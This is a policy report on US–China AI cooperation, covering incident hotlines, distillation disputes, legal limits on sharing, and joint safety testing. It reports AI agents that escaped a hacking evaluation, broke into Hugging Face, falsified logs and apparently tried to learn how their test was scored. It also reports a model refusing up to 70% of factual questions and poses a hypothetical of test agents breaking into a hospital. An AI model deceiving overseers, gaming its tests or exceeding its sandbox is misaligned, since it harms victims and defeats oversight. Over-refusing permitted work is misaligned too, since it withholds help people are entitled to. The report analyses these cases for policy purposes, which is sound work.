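The most detailed design so far comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent body through which the two countries would write shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange routine information, set up procedures for notifying each other of an incident, and review each case afterwards.

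Representatives appointed by each government would lead a coordinating group. Godek and Elmgren borrow this arrangement from the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, an earlier series of high-level talks between the two countries. The group would have subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, each with lead agencies. The subgroups would cover both military and civilian matters, but existing defence channels would handle incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as an autonomous vessel straying too close to a foreign ship. The two governments would introduce the structure in phases.

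The design resolves several of the open questions. Agreed definitions would set the threshold, and the subgroups would let labs join the discussions without acting as diplomats. The review after each incident may be the most valuable part, because both sides would learn which warnings arrived late or left out something important.

Its obvious weakness is that a company representative might be slow to describe a failure in front of officials from a rival power, particularly while regulators at home are investigating the same failure. Industry members could instead help write the definitions and leave incident reports to their own government. That would protect the companies better, but the reports would take longer to arrive.

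### Lessons from older hotlines

Godek and Elmgren draw on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. They argue that the two countries can keep such talks going if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides benefit.

Its record is mixed. In August 2022, China cancelled a round of these maritime talks, along with other military meetings, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks later resumed, but they had stopped while tension was high and American and Chinese forces were operating close to each other, when a misunderstanding would have been most dangerous.

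The defence telephone link, a secure line between the two defence ministries, has had a similar problem. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, complained in 2021 that a hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room. Americans tend to see a hotline as a safety device that should work regardless of politics, but Beijing has sometimes treated answering as a concession and could do the same with calls about AI.

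The United States and the Soviet Union did better with the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972. Their ships and aircraft had been shadowing each other at close range and sometimes colliding. The agreement gave crews specific rules, including a ban on mock attacks, and officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. It helped that the navies were discussing things they could see. A warship flies a flag and its captain takes orders from a government, whereas an AI agent can run on rented servers in a third country and is owned by a private company that may not know what the agent is doing.

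These cases suggest a change to the Godek and Elmgren design. The notification line should be legally and practically separate from the meetings, with its own staff and a commitment to answer even when the rest of the dialogue is suspended. China might still ignore the line in a crisis, but it could walk out of a meeting in protest without also cutting off the warnings.

### Agents in a hospital, hour by hour

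Chan gives an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital as an example of an incident that would justify a call. The case below is invented, but two events in 2026 show roughly how it might unfold.

The first is the break-in at Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

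The second involves the Chinese technology company Tencent. In October, a group of cyber investigators reported a "fleet" of agents linked to Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division acknowledged that some agents showed "unintended web-browsing behavior" but said it had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. According to Khaleej Times, the company traced the activity to evaluations of models made by third parties. In both cases, an outsider publicly reported the activity before the company running the agents explained it.

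Suppose an American lab is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model, and some of its agents reach the internet and enter a Chinese hospital's network. It is noon in Beijing and around midnight in Washington.

| Hour | In China | In the United States | What the channel would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agents log in with a stolen password, and nobody notices | The lab's monitoring raises no alarm | Nothing yet |
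| 3 | Technicians find an intruder and take patient records offline, but do not know that it is an AI system | The lab and the government know nothing | A quick route from the hospital to the right ministry |
| 6 | Officials trace the traffic to rented American servers and decide to ask Washington about it | A duty officer receives the question before dawn | Staff on call day and night, and a standard form listing the target, times and network addresses |
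| 8 | The hospital is sending emergency patients elsewhere | The officer rings the labs one by one | A contact at every lab who can search its records at once |
| 16 | Officials are still waiting | One lab finds a matching test, stops it and tells the officer | Agreement on what the lab must hand over |
| 18 | The hospital changes the stolen password and removes what the agents left behind | Washington confirms that the agents came from an American lab and have stopped | A secure way to send technical details |
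| 48 | Investigators compare the explanation with the hospital's own records | The lab works out how the agents escaped | A way to correct earlier answers |

This timetable is optimistic. OpenAI took a week to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face attack, although a lab that has exact times and addresses can search faster than one that suspects nothing. If an American official had asked the company on 14 July whether it was responsible, it might well have honestly said no. If the official had then passed that answer on to a foreign government, it would have looked like a lie six days later. Both sides should therefore be able to answer "we do not know yet", and should expect that answer in the first hours.

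Beijing would also have to decide whether the explanation was true. Before the Shenzhen summit, researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

If the intrusion stops within minutes of the lab shutting down its test, the lab very probably controlled the agents, though that doesn't show what it wanted them to do. The choice of targets is slightly better evidence of intent. Agents that tried hundreds of unrelated websites before finding a weak hospital look less like a military operation than agents that went straight for a hospital near a naval base. It would also be some evidence of an accident if Washington had called first, or had sent details that helped the hospital recover.

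The agents' instructions and working notes would be the best evidence of intent. For its August report on the Hugging Face case, the evaluator METR examined the agents' reasoning and their messages to each other, and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. That is strong evidence of an accident. But the American lab in this example would be very reluctant to give Chinese investigators the same access, because the records could expose the model's abilities and the design of the test.

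The records may not be trustworthy either. The Hugging Face agents falsified logs without anyone telling them to, so a lab could hand over false evidence in good faith. A government that wanted to disguise an attack as an escaped test could also fabricate logs. Beijing would do better to rely mainly on the hospital's own records and ask the lab for a few facts to check against them, such as the exact times the agents started and stopped. These facts could make hasty retaliation less likely, though they would not prove that the intrusion was an accident.

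If the agents had instead come from a Chinese lab and entered an American hospital, Washington would face the added difficulty that the company running them might be testing somebody else's model, as in the Tencent case. The channel therefore needs to reach whoever is operating the agents, because the operator could stop the test and the model's developer might not know about it. With an open-weight model, the operator could be a criminal group in a third country that neither government can identify. Beijing could then only deny involvement and offer to help investigate.

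### How much to expect

The sceptics mostly doubt that the channel will lead to anything larger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, so in his view neither side will easily accept limits on the competition. He still thinks talking could build some confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

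Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He says even a modest channel would face a problem because Chinese labs fear disclosures that could damage the reputations they are already struggling to build abroad. American labs have disclosed more, but only after hacks that outsiders had noticed or would probably have discovered. Companies in both countries have a strong reason to keep incidents quiet when they can.

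Supporters argue that the two countries should build the channel before they need it. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns that major powers trust each other so little that one could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to make a habit of talking. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could support later cooperation.

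The channel could be worth having even if McGuire is right about the politics, because a warning about an incident at a hospital does not require either country to slow its AI development. The case for the channel is weaker if people expect it to reveal how advanced the other side's models are or to show that a lab keeps its promises. A government will probably report incidents that the other side has already noticed and stay silent about many that the other side has not.

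The two sides could test the line with little effort by sending each other practice notices a few times a year, including some at night and on public holidays, and recording how long each reply took. They could also review incidents that are already public, such as the Hugging Face and Tencent cases, and compare what each would have reported and when. Neither exercise would expose new secrets, and an unanswered practice notice would show that the line needed fixing before a real emergency.

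## Distillation, trade secrets and the law

An incident notice contains little that a rival could sell, but most other things a lab might share have commercial value. American labs believe Chinese competitors have already been taking some of them through distillation. The same people are involved in this dispute and the safety talks. Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened Chinese firms with sanctions over distillation in July 2026, two months before he proposed the incident channel.

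### How distillation works

A developer starts with questions in an area where its own model is weak, such as repairing software. It sends them to a stronger model, the "teacher", and saves the answers. It then discards the answers that are wrong or badly written and trains its own model, the "student", to reproduce the rest.

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a question x and a saved answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

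loss = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, based on the question and the answer so far. That token adds 2.3 to the loss if p is 0.1, but only 0.22 if p is 0.8. Over many answers, the student learns to write much like the teacher. A company distilling its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to all the other possible tokens, which carry more information, while a customer usually gets only the text.

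Even a few thousand answers from one model can be useful for training another. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a second OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

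The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of having Claude, Anthropic's model, grade answers against a scoring guide. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Copiers also want the teacher's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because it shows the student how to reach an answer.

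The student model can learn whatever appears in the text, including how to break down a problem or when to test a piece of code. It does not get the teacher's weights or design, and it still needs a good base model. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks. Pretraining, the large first stage, depends much more on access to chips.

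Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible, since someone collecting answers about code has little reason to collect refusals. But a lab can add its own safeguards, and CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests.

### The accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. In September Anthropic named seven labs and gave much larger numbers. The table combines the February figures with those in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).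 A dash means there is no total to compare.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
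| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic also says that Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and passed off the answers as coming from its Kimi model.

These totals are a poor measure of how much each lab learned. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. The totals also cover different periods, two weeks for DeepSeek and three months for Alibaba, so they are not directly comparable.

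On 8 September the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made their own accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

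Parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek might have used it for a later version of V3, but then the advisory's dates are wrong. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot copied, though OpenAI gives away that model's weights under a permissive licence. These mistakes don't clear either company, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory alone.

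### What is documented and what is inferred

The Reuters review is the best independent evidence because it draws on what Chinese researchers and companies wrote. It shows that training on the outputs of American models is common in China and that some of this work took place at Alibaba. But the published projects are fairly small and do not show that anyone used fake accounts.

Most of the evidence for the large covert campaigns comes from Anthropic. It can see the requests on its own servers, and it says other companies saw the same behaviour on theirs. Anthropic had to infer which lab was behind the requests from network addresses, payment methods and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That would be strong evidence if outsiders could check it, but Anthropic's reports summarise the records without publishing them. Anthropic also competes with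 these labs and uses its findings to argue for export controls.

It is harder to know whether a lab used the answers to train a finished model. Anthropic watched MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Zhipu and SenseTime allegedly used Claude to help build their training systems, which would have let Anthropic see part of the process directly.

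The claim that distillation explains most of China's progress has much weaker support. One US official told Reuters that it is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and pointed to advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in Kimi K3 and credits changes to its architecture. The three agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 in July, so Moonshot could have used that data only late in training. Both the architecture and the Claude data may have helped.

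If distillation were essential to Chinese labs, blocking it should slow them down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) suggests that this may be happening, and Z.ai's GLM-5.5 has missed its expected November release. But the delay is weak evidence about the importance of distillation, because Washington also tightened access to overseas data centres that month, and one of Reuters' sources said those limits could push GLM-5.5 into 2027.

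### Beijing's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. Its statement, which Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reports at length, calls distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the United States. The ministry accuses Washington of double standards because US companies have distilled Chinese models, and it promises countermeasures if the United States punishes Chinese firms. Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* says the agencies gave no evidence.

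The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary, and both Anthropic and the three agencies accept that it can be legitimate. The double-standards argument is weaker, because a company that publishes a model's weights under an open licence has usually agreed to such uses in advance, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models without permission. The ministry's better reply is that the American terms are unfair because they shut out whole countries. But an unfair contract would not obviously excuse using fake accounts or forwarding customers' private messages to another company.

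The two governments are closer in private than in public. At meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation but told their American counterparts that they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual-property theft, though they made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to tell ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection. A rule against false identities would be easier for Beijing to accept than a rule against distillation, and it would cover much of what Anthropic describes. George Chen of The Asia Group told The Straits Times that distillation could come up at later meetings of the AI dialogue.

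### Safety testers need the same text

Safety researchers and competitors trying to copy a model both want long records of it at work, especially its reasoning. METR needed the reasoning and messages of the agents that broke into Hugging Face to work out why they did it. A competitor could use similar records as training data. The Shanghai project needed only about 5,000 answers, and a thorough safety test might produce that many.

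Defences against copying can also hinder testing. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning before it responds, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. A tester who sees only the summary could miss the step where a model considered deceiving its user. The three agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. If a company did that to a foreign institute's test account, the institute would unknowingly publish wrong results. Any exchange with China would therefore need special accounts with these defences switched off, and a limit on how much text testers could take off the premises.

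### How American labs share with each other

American labs share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor any Chinese company is a member.

In March 2025 all the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. A vulnerability might be a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. A threat might be a sign that someone is trying to break into a lab's systems. Capabilities of concern are dangerous abilities in the models themselves. A year later, the Forum's *Progress Update* stressed chemical, biological, radiological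 and nuclear risks and advanced cyber threats.

The sharing is voluntary, and members' lawyers helped define its scope, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. A member therefore doesn't appear to break any rule by keeping an embarrassing jailbreak to itself. These companies share a legal system and have met for three years, but even they want more protection. The Forum's May 2026 brief called for clearer frameworks to enable and encourage sharing (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

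The Forum may also be helping its members defend against Chinese labs. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* links it to a joint effort against distillation. The site is a weak source because it mainly repackages other outlets' news, but Anthropic does say that it gives technical indicators of distillation to other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. If the Forum plays this role, inviting DeepSeek or Moonshot to join would be awkward. A US–China exchange would do better to copy the Forum's three categories and set up a separate body.

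In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results that August. They worked through ordinary API access, with some external safeguards relaxed, and neither company shared its model weights.

Both companies' models showed weaknesses. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and got more wrong. When instructions conflicted, the Claude models were good at following the correct ones, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including planning attacks. It rated o3 about as well behaved as its own models, or better.

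Each company knew its own models better than the other's, which could have skewed the comparison, and neither tested the other's unreleased systems. Still, the exercise shows that rivals can share uncomfortable findings without sharing the underlying technology. A few weeks before the results appeared, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its commercial terms but said it would keep access open for safety testing. An American and a Chinese lab could also separate ordinary access from safety testing in a contract, although the law would make the contract harder to carry out.

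### American law

US export controls would be the first obstacle if an American lab and Z.ai wanted to exchange an incident summary, a set of test questions, the results, the logs of a training run and a model's weights. The controls cover unpublished technical information as well as goods, and the Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025. An American company needs a licence to send a listed firm almost anything the rules cover, so emailing Z.ai unpublished testing software would probably require one, while sending the same file to Moonshot might not. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Washington had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation by mid-October, but a new listing could suddenly stop an exchange.

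Export controls generally do not apply to published information. The easiest legal way for the American lab to share its questions with Z.ai would therefore be to post them online, but publishing them would ruin the test.

The rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. If a Chinese engineer on a work visa saw controlled source code on a screen at a meeting in San Francisco, the host would have exported it to China. Permanent residents are exempt. The host would have to check the immigration status of everyone in the room and the export classification of every document. A test of biological or chemical weapons knowledge needs particular care because the answer key may contain controlled information.

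In January 2025 the Biden administration announced that companies would need a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May before they had to comply. The law is more helpful for sharing incident summaries, because the controls on hacking technology exempt information exchanged for "cyber incident response" with the people responsible for fixing the problem. A lab could probably use that exemption to send a Chinese hospital the details it needed to remove an intruder.

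Antitrust law covers what competitors agree to do with the information they share. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a jailbreak is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission took a similar view of properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats. Sharing release dates, prices or plans to buy computing power would be risky, because competitors could use the information to coordinate. A promise by several labs to hold back their next models until all had passed a test would be riskier still because, although it might improve safety, it would be an agreement among competitors to delay a product.

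Trade-secret law protects valuable information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If a lab gave Z.ai its training logs without a confidentiality agreement, the lab could lose the right to sue anyone who later used them. With an agreement, the lab could sue, but winning in an American court might not get the information back from Beijing. A separate federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. A US official would need that authority or the lab's consent to forward a lab's technical report through the incident channel.

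Trade secret law also leaves the status of distillation uncertain. The federal statute allows reverse engineering, and a developer could argue that studying a product's answers qualifies. But the statute treats misrepresentation as an improper means of getting a secret, so using fake accounts could weaken that defence. A court would still have to decide whether answers that Anthropic sells to millions of customers contain a secret.

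### Chinese law

Chinese law would also limit what Z.ai could share. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without government approval. If the FBI asked for records of an escaped AI agent, Z.ai would need that approval before sending them. CAISI is not a law-enforcement agency, so the rule might not apply to its requests, but Z.ai would still need a security assessment before sending abroad any data that regulators class as "important".

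The state-secrets law is harder to plan around because its categories are broad. They include science, technology and economic development, and the 2024 revision added protection for "work secrets", official matters that fall short of a state secret. A lab that does work for a ministry might not know whether one of its test results qualified. Its lawyers would probably tell it to ask first, and the delay could outweigh the benefit of the exchange. Foreign auditors have faced similar uncertainty over Chinese companies' files.

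A narrower Chinese rule, in force since 2021, would directly affect incident reports. It requires technology companies to report newly found software flaws in their products to the government within two days, and it forbids sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the maker of the affected product. If a Chinese lab's agent broke into an American company through an unpublished flaw, the lab could tell the software's maker but perhaps not the victim.

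China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020 it added some AI technologies, including systems that recommend content to users, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok. Z.ai would have to check the catalogue before sharing a training method. Chinese labs publish weights openly, so the rules clearly allow some transfers, though Beijing could tighten them. An agreement to slow development would also face China's Anti-Monopoly Law, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict new technology unless they qualify for an exemption.

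### Which items are easiest to share

Legal and commercial risks do not always go together. Weights are the most valuable thing most American labs own, but a Chinese lab that has already published its weights loses nothing by giving them to an American tester. Fist, Khan and colleagues distinguish broad technical trends from specific breakthroughs in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They think frontier labs in both countries probably know most of the trends already, so publishing them would give neither country an advantage. A breakthrough that foreign competitors lack is far more sensitive. The ratings below are judgments based on the laws and cases above.

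| Item | Legal risk | Commercial risk | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident summary | Low to medium: Chinese limits on unpublished flaws, and trade secrets if the summary is detailed | Low to medium: harm to reputation, and hints about an unreleased model | Times, targets, network addresses and whether the system has stopped |
| Test questions | Medium: export licences for listed firms, and controlled facts in weapons tests | Medium: other labs can train on them | The design of the test, with each side writing its own questions |
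| Test results | Low for scores on released models, higher for unreleased ones | Low for scores, high for full transcripts | Scores, error rates and a few agreed examples |
| Training logs | High: export controls, trade secrets, and Chinese data and secrecy rules | High: methods, failures and plans | An answer to one agreed question, which someone both sides trust has checked |
| Weights | High for a closed American model, low for one already published | Very high if closed, almost none if published | Supervised access through an interface |

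Some of the safer forms of data sharing give the other side less to check. For example, a lab could report that its model gave dangerous help in 3 of 200 attempts without handing over the answers. The other side would have to trust the number or run the test itself.

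## Exchanging test methods and testing the other side's models

To check a rival's safety score independently, a lab or government needs a sound test and access to the rival's model. American and Chinese specialists have discussed tests since 2023, mostly unofficially. Western governments have also tested Chinese open-weight models without asking permission.

### The unofficial talks

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met in Geneva with counterparts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions. According to the Financial Times, which revealed the meetings in January 2024, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, and Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly in the Middle East, convened the talks with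 the knowledge of the American, British and Chinese governments.

The participants discussed technical cooperation and policy proposals, but they do not appear to have published a joint test. This may be partly because of who was invited. Tsinghua's researchers could agree that a test was sensible, but they could not commit a Chinese company to running it. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the labs whose models the US government now tests, were only a few months old at the time.

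The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists from China and the West, have produced more written proposals. In the first statement, in late 2023, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others warned that advanced AI could threaten human existence. They called for an international regulator, compulsory registration and auditing of advanced systems, and instant shutdown procedures, and wanted developers to spend 30 percent of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines, including that no system should help design weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for research on how countries could verify each other's safety claims.

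These proposals depend on tests that can show when a model has crossed a red line, and the scientists did not provide those tests. The signatories also spoke only for themselves, and neither government has adopted the 30 percent figure.

### Which research is safest to share

Joint safety research can backfire in several ways. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four risks:

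- The work could make AI models everywhere more capable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it safer but also more useful.
- It could help the trailing country catch up.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI. Researchers who want to know whether a model could attack a power grid may first have to describe the grid's weak points.
- A partner could use the project to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

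They then compare four areas of research: methods for verifying claims about AI systems, common protocols, shared infrastructure, and evaluations. They judge verification and protocols the safest.

Verification is a relatively safe area for cooperation because a verifier checks a claim the other side has already made. Confirming that a lab trained a model on a named dataset reveals less than finding out what the lab trained it on. Research on how to measure the compute used in a training run is also unlikely to make any model more capable. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed surveillance flights over their territory but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A partner could still build a hidden flaw into a verification tool and use it to fake compliance. To reduce this risk, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing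 the tools in public and paying outsiders who find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a shared definition of an incident or a rule for what a developer does when a model crosses a danger threshold. They mostly record what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little. The risk is more political, because states and companies tend to push for standards that suit them.

Evaluations are riskier to share because a good tester tries to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A rival who learns a new technique like this can use it to improve its models as well as its tests. A test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to develop that ability a way to measure their progress.

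The risk of sharing infrastructure depends on what is shared. A joint computing cluster could be used to train almost any model, but software for running tests is fairly harmless. AISI publishes a testing program called Inspect, which CAISI uses to test Chinese models. A Chinese institute could download it too.

This ranking rests on expert judgment and covers the risks of cooperation but not the benefits. Verification research could be the safest to share and still take years to produce useful results, while evaluations already exist. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues, so he is hardly neutral about whether the two countries should cooperate. But the paper is cautious about evaluations, the area where Bessent expected the two governments to exchange practices.

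### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks some exchange of testing methods is worth the risk. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country builds its own safeguards because it needs them, whatever the other does. The two also share information about new threats and ways to detect and reduce dangerous abilities. He would welcome a binding agreement, but his approach does not depend on one.

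Sheehan expects both sides to learn something. American researchers have worked on frontier safety for longer, while Chinese regulators have run compulsory registration and testing for four years. He thinks the United States could learn from how Chinese regulators and technical experts keep their standards up to date, though he doesn't want it to copy China's rules, many of which conflict with free speech.

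One way to decide what to share is to weigh the safety a technique adds against the capability it adds. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. If a technical exchange looks too risky, the two sides can talk about testing in more general terms.

The percentages are only an illustration, and real ones would be hard to calculate. A developer could find that a change cut harmful answers by a quarter, but safety and capability have no common unit. Which capability improves also matters, since a 2 percent gain in writing essays is less worrying than a 2 percent gain in designing viruses. Sheehan's rule works best for clear cases. A way to remove papers on dangerous viruses from training data would pass easily, and a prompting trick that only raises scores would fail. Training on human ratings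 falls in between.

Sheehan also expects talks to show each side how well the other understands a risk. If Chinese officials say they are testing for some danger, the Americans can't take their word for it, but they could often tell from a few detailed questions whether anyone had thought seriously about it. That could correct the assumption that the other side is doing nothing. He accepts that officials who understand a risk may still fail to act on it. He also says the United States should walk away if China offers safety work only in return for looser chip controls.

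### An example: testing for help with pathogens

A test of whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen shows how this might work. Both countries have reason to want such a test. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from the combination of AI and biology.

To build such a test, designers would first identify the steps in making a pathogen that most amateurs fail at. They would write questions about those steps, and experts would write the correct answers. The designers would then try to get the model's best performance, grade its answers, and perhaps compare them with the answers of people using only a search engine.

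The questions and answers are the most sensitive part. A list of the steps where amateurs fail, with their solutions, comes close to a manual. Each country's own biologists can write questions, so sharing the list would add little safety and would fail Sheehan's rule. Sharing any prompting tricks that improved the model's answers would also fail the rule. But the institutes could safely discuss how many experts should check each question, how to grade a partly correct answer, and how to run the comparison with people who have no AI help.

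CAISI already uses a simpler test that avoids part of the problem. It asks models sensitive biology questions and records whether they comply and how much detail they give. Because the test doesn't check accuracy, it doesn't need a full set of correct answers. But a confident wrong answer counts against a model as much as a useful one, so the score measures willingness to help more than ability.

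If each institute wrote its own secret questions, the two institutes would need to know whether their sets were equally difficult. To find out, each could run its set on the same open-weight model. Suppose the model answers 60 percent of the American questions correctly and 40 percent of the Chinese ones. Its odds of success are 1.5 on the American set and about 0.67 on the Chinese set, a ratio of 2.25. If several other models gave a similar ratio, each institute could roughly convert the other's scores without seeing the other's questions. If the ratio varied widely, the two tests would probably be measuring different things, and the institutes would need to revise them.

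### Testing Chinese models without consent

A foreign institute can start testing a model without this diplomacy if the model's weights are published. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but less capable than the leading American models.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table shows some of CAISI's scores, in percent.

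| Test | Questions public? | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 91 | 90 |
| Olympiad-style science problems (FrontierScience) | Yes | 72 | 74 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | Yes | 79 | 74 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 46 | 32, partly estimated |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 60 | 44 |
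| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | No, though a few outsiders may have seen them | 63 | 46 |

As with GLM-5.2, the widest gaps are on tests with hidden questions, but V4 also trails by 14 points on the public hacking test.

To combine the scores, CAISI adapts a method designed for school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and it assumes that the model's probability p of solving the task is

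p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. Opus 4.6 scores 999 and V4 scores 800, so Opus 4.6 should succeed about three-quarters of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. CAISI estimates the lag in months by comparing scores like these with the release dates of American models.

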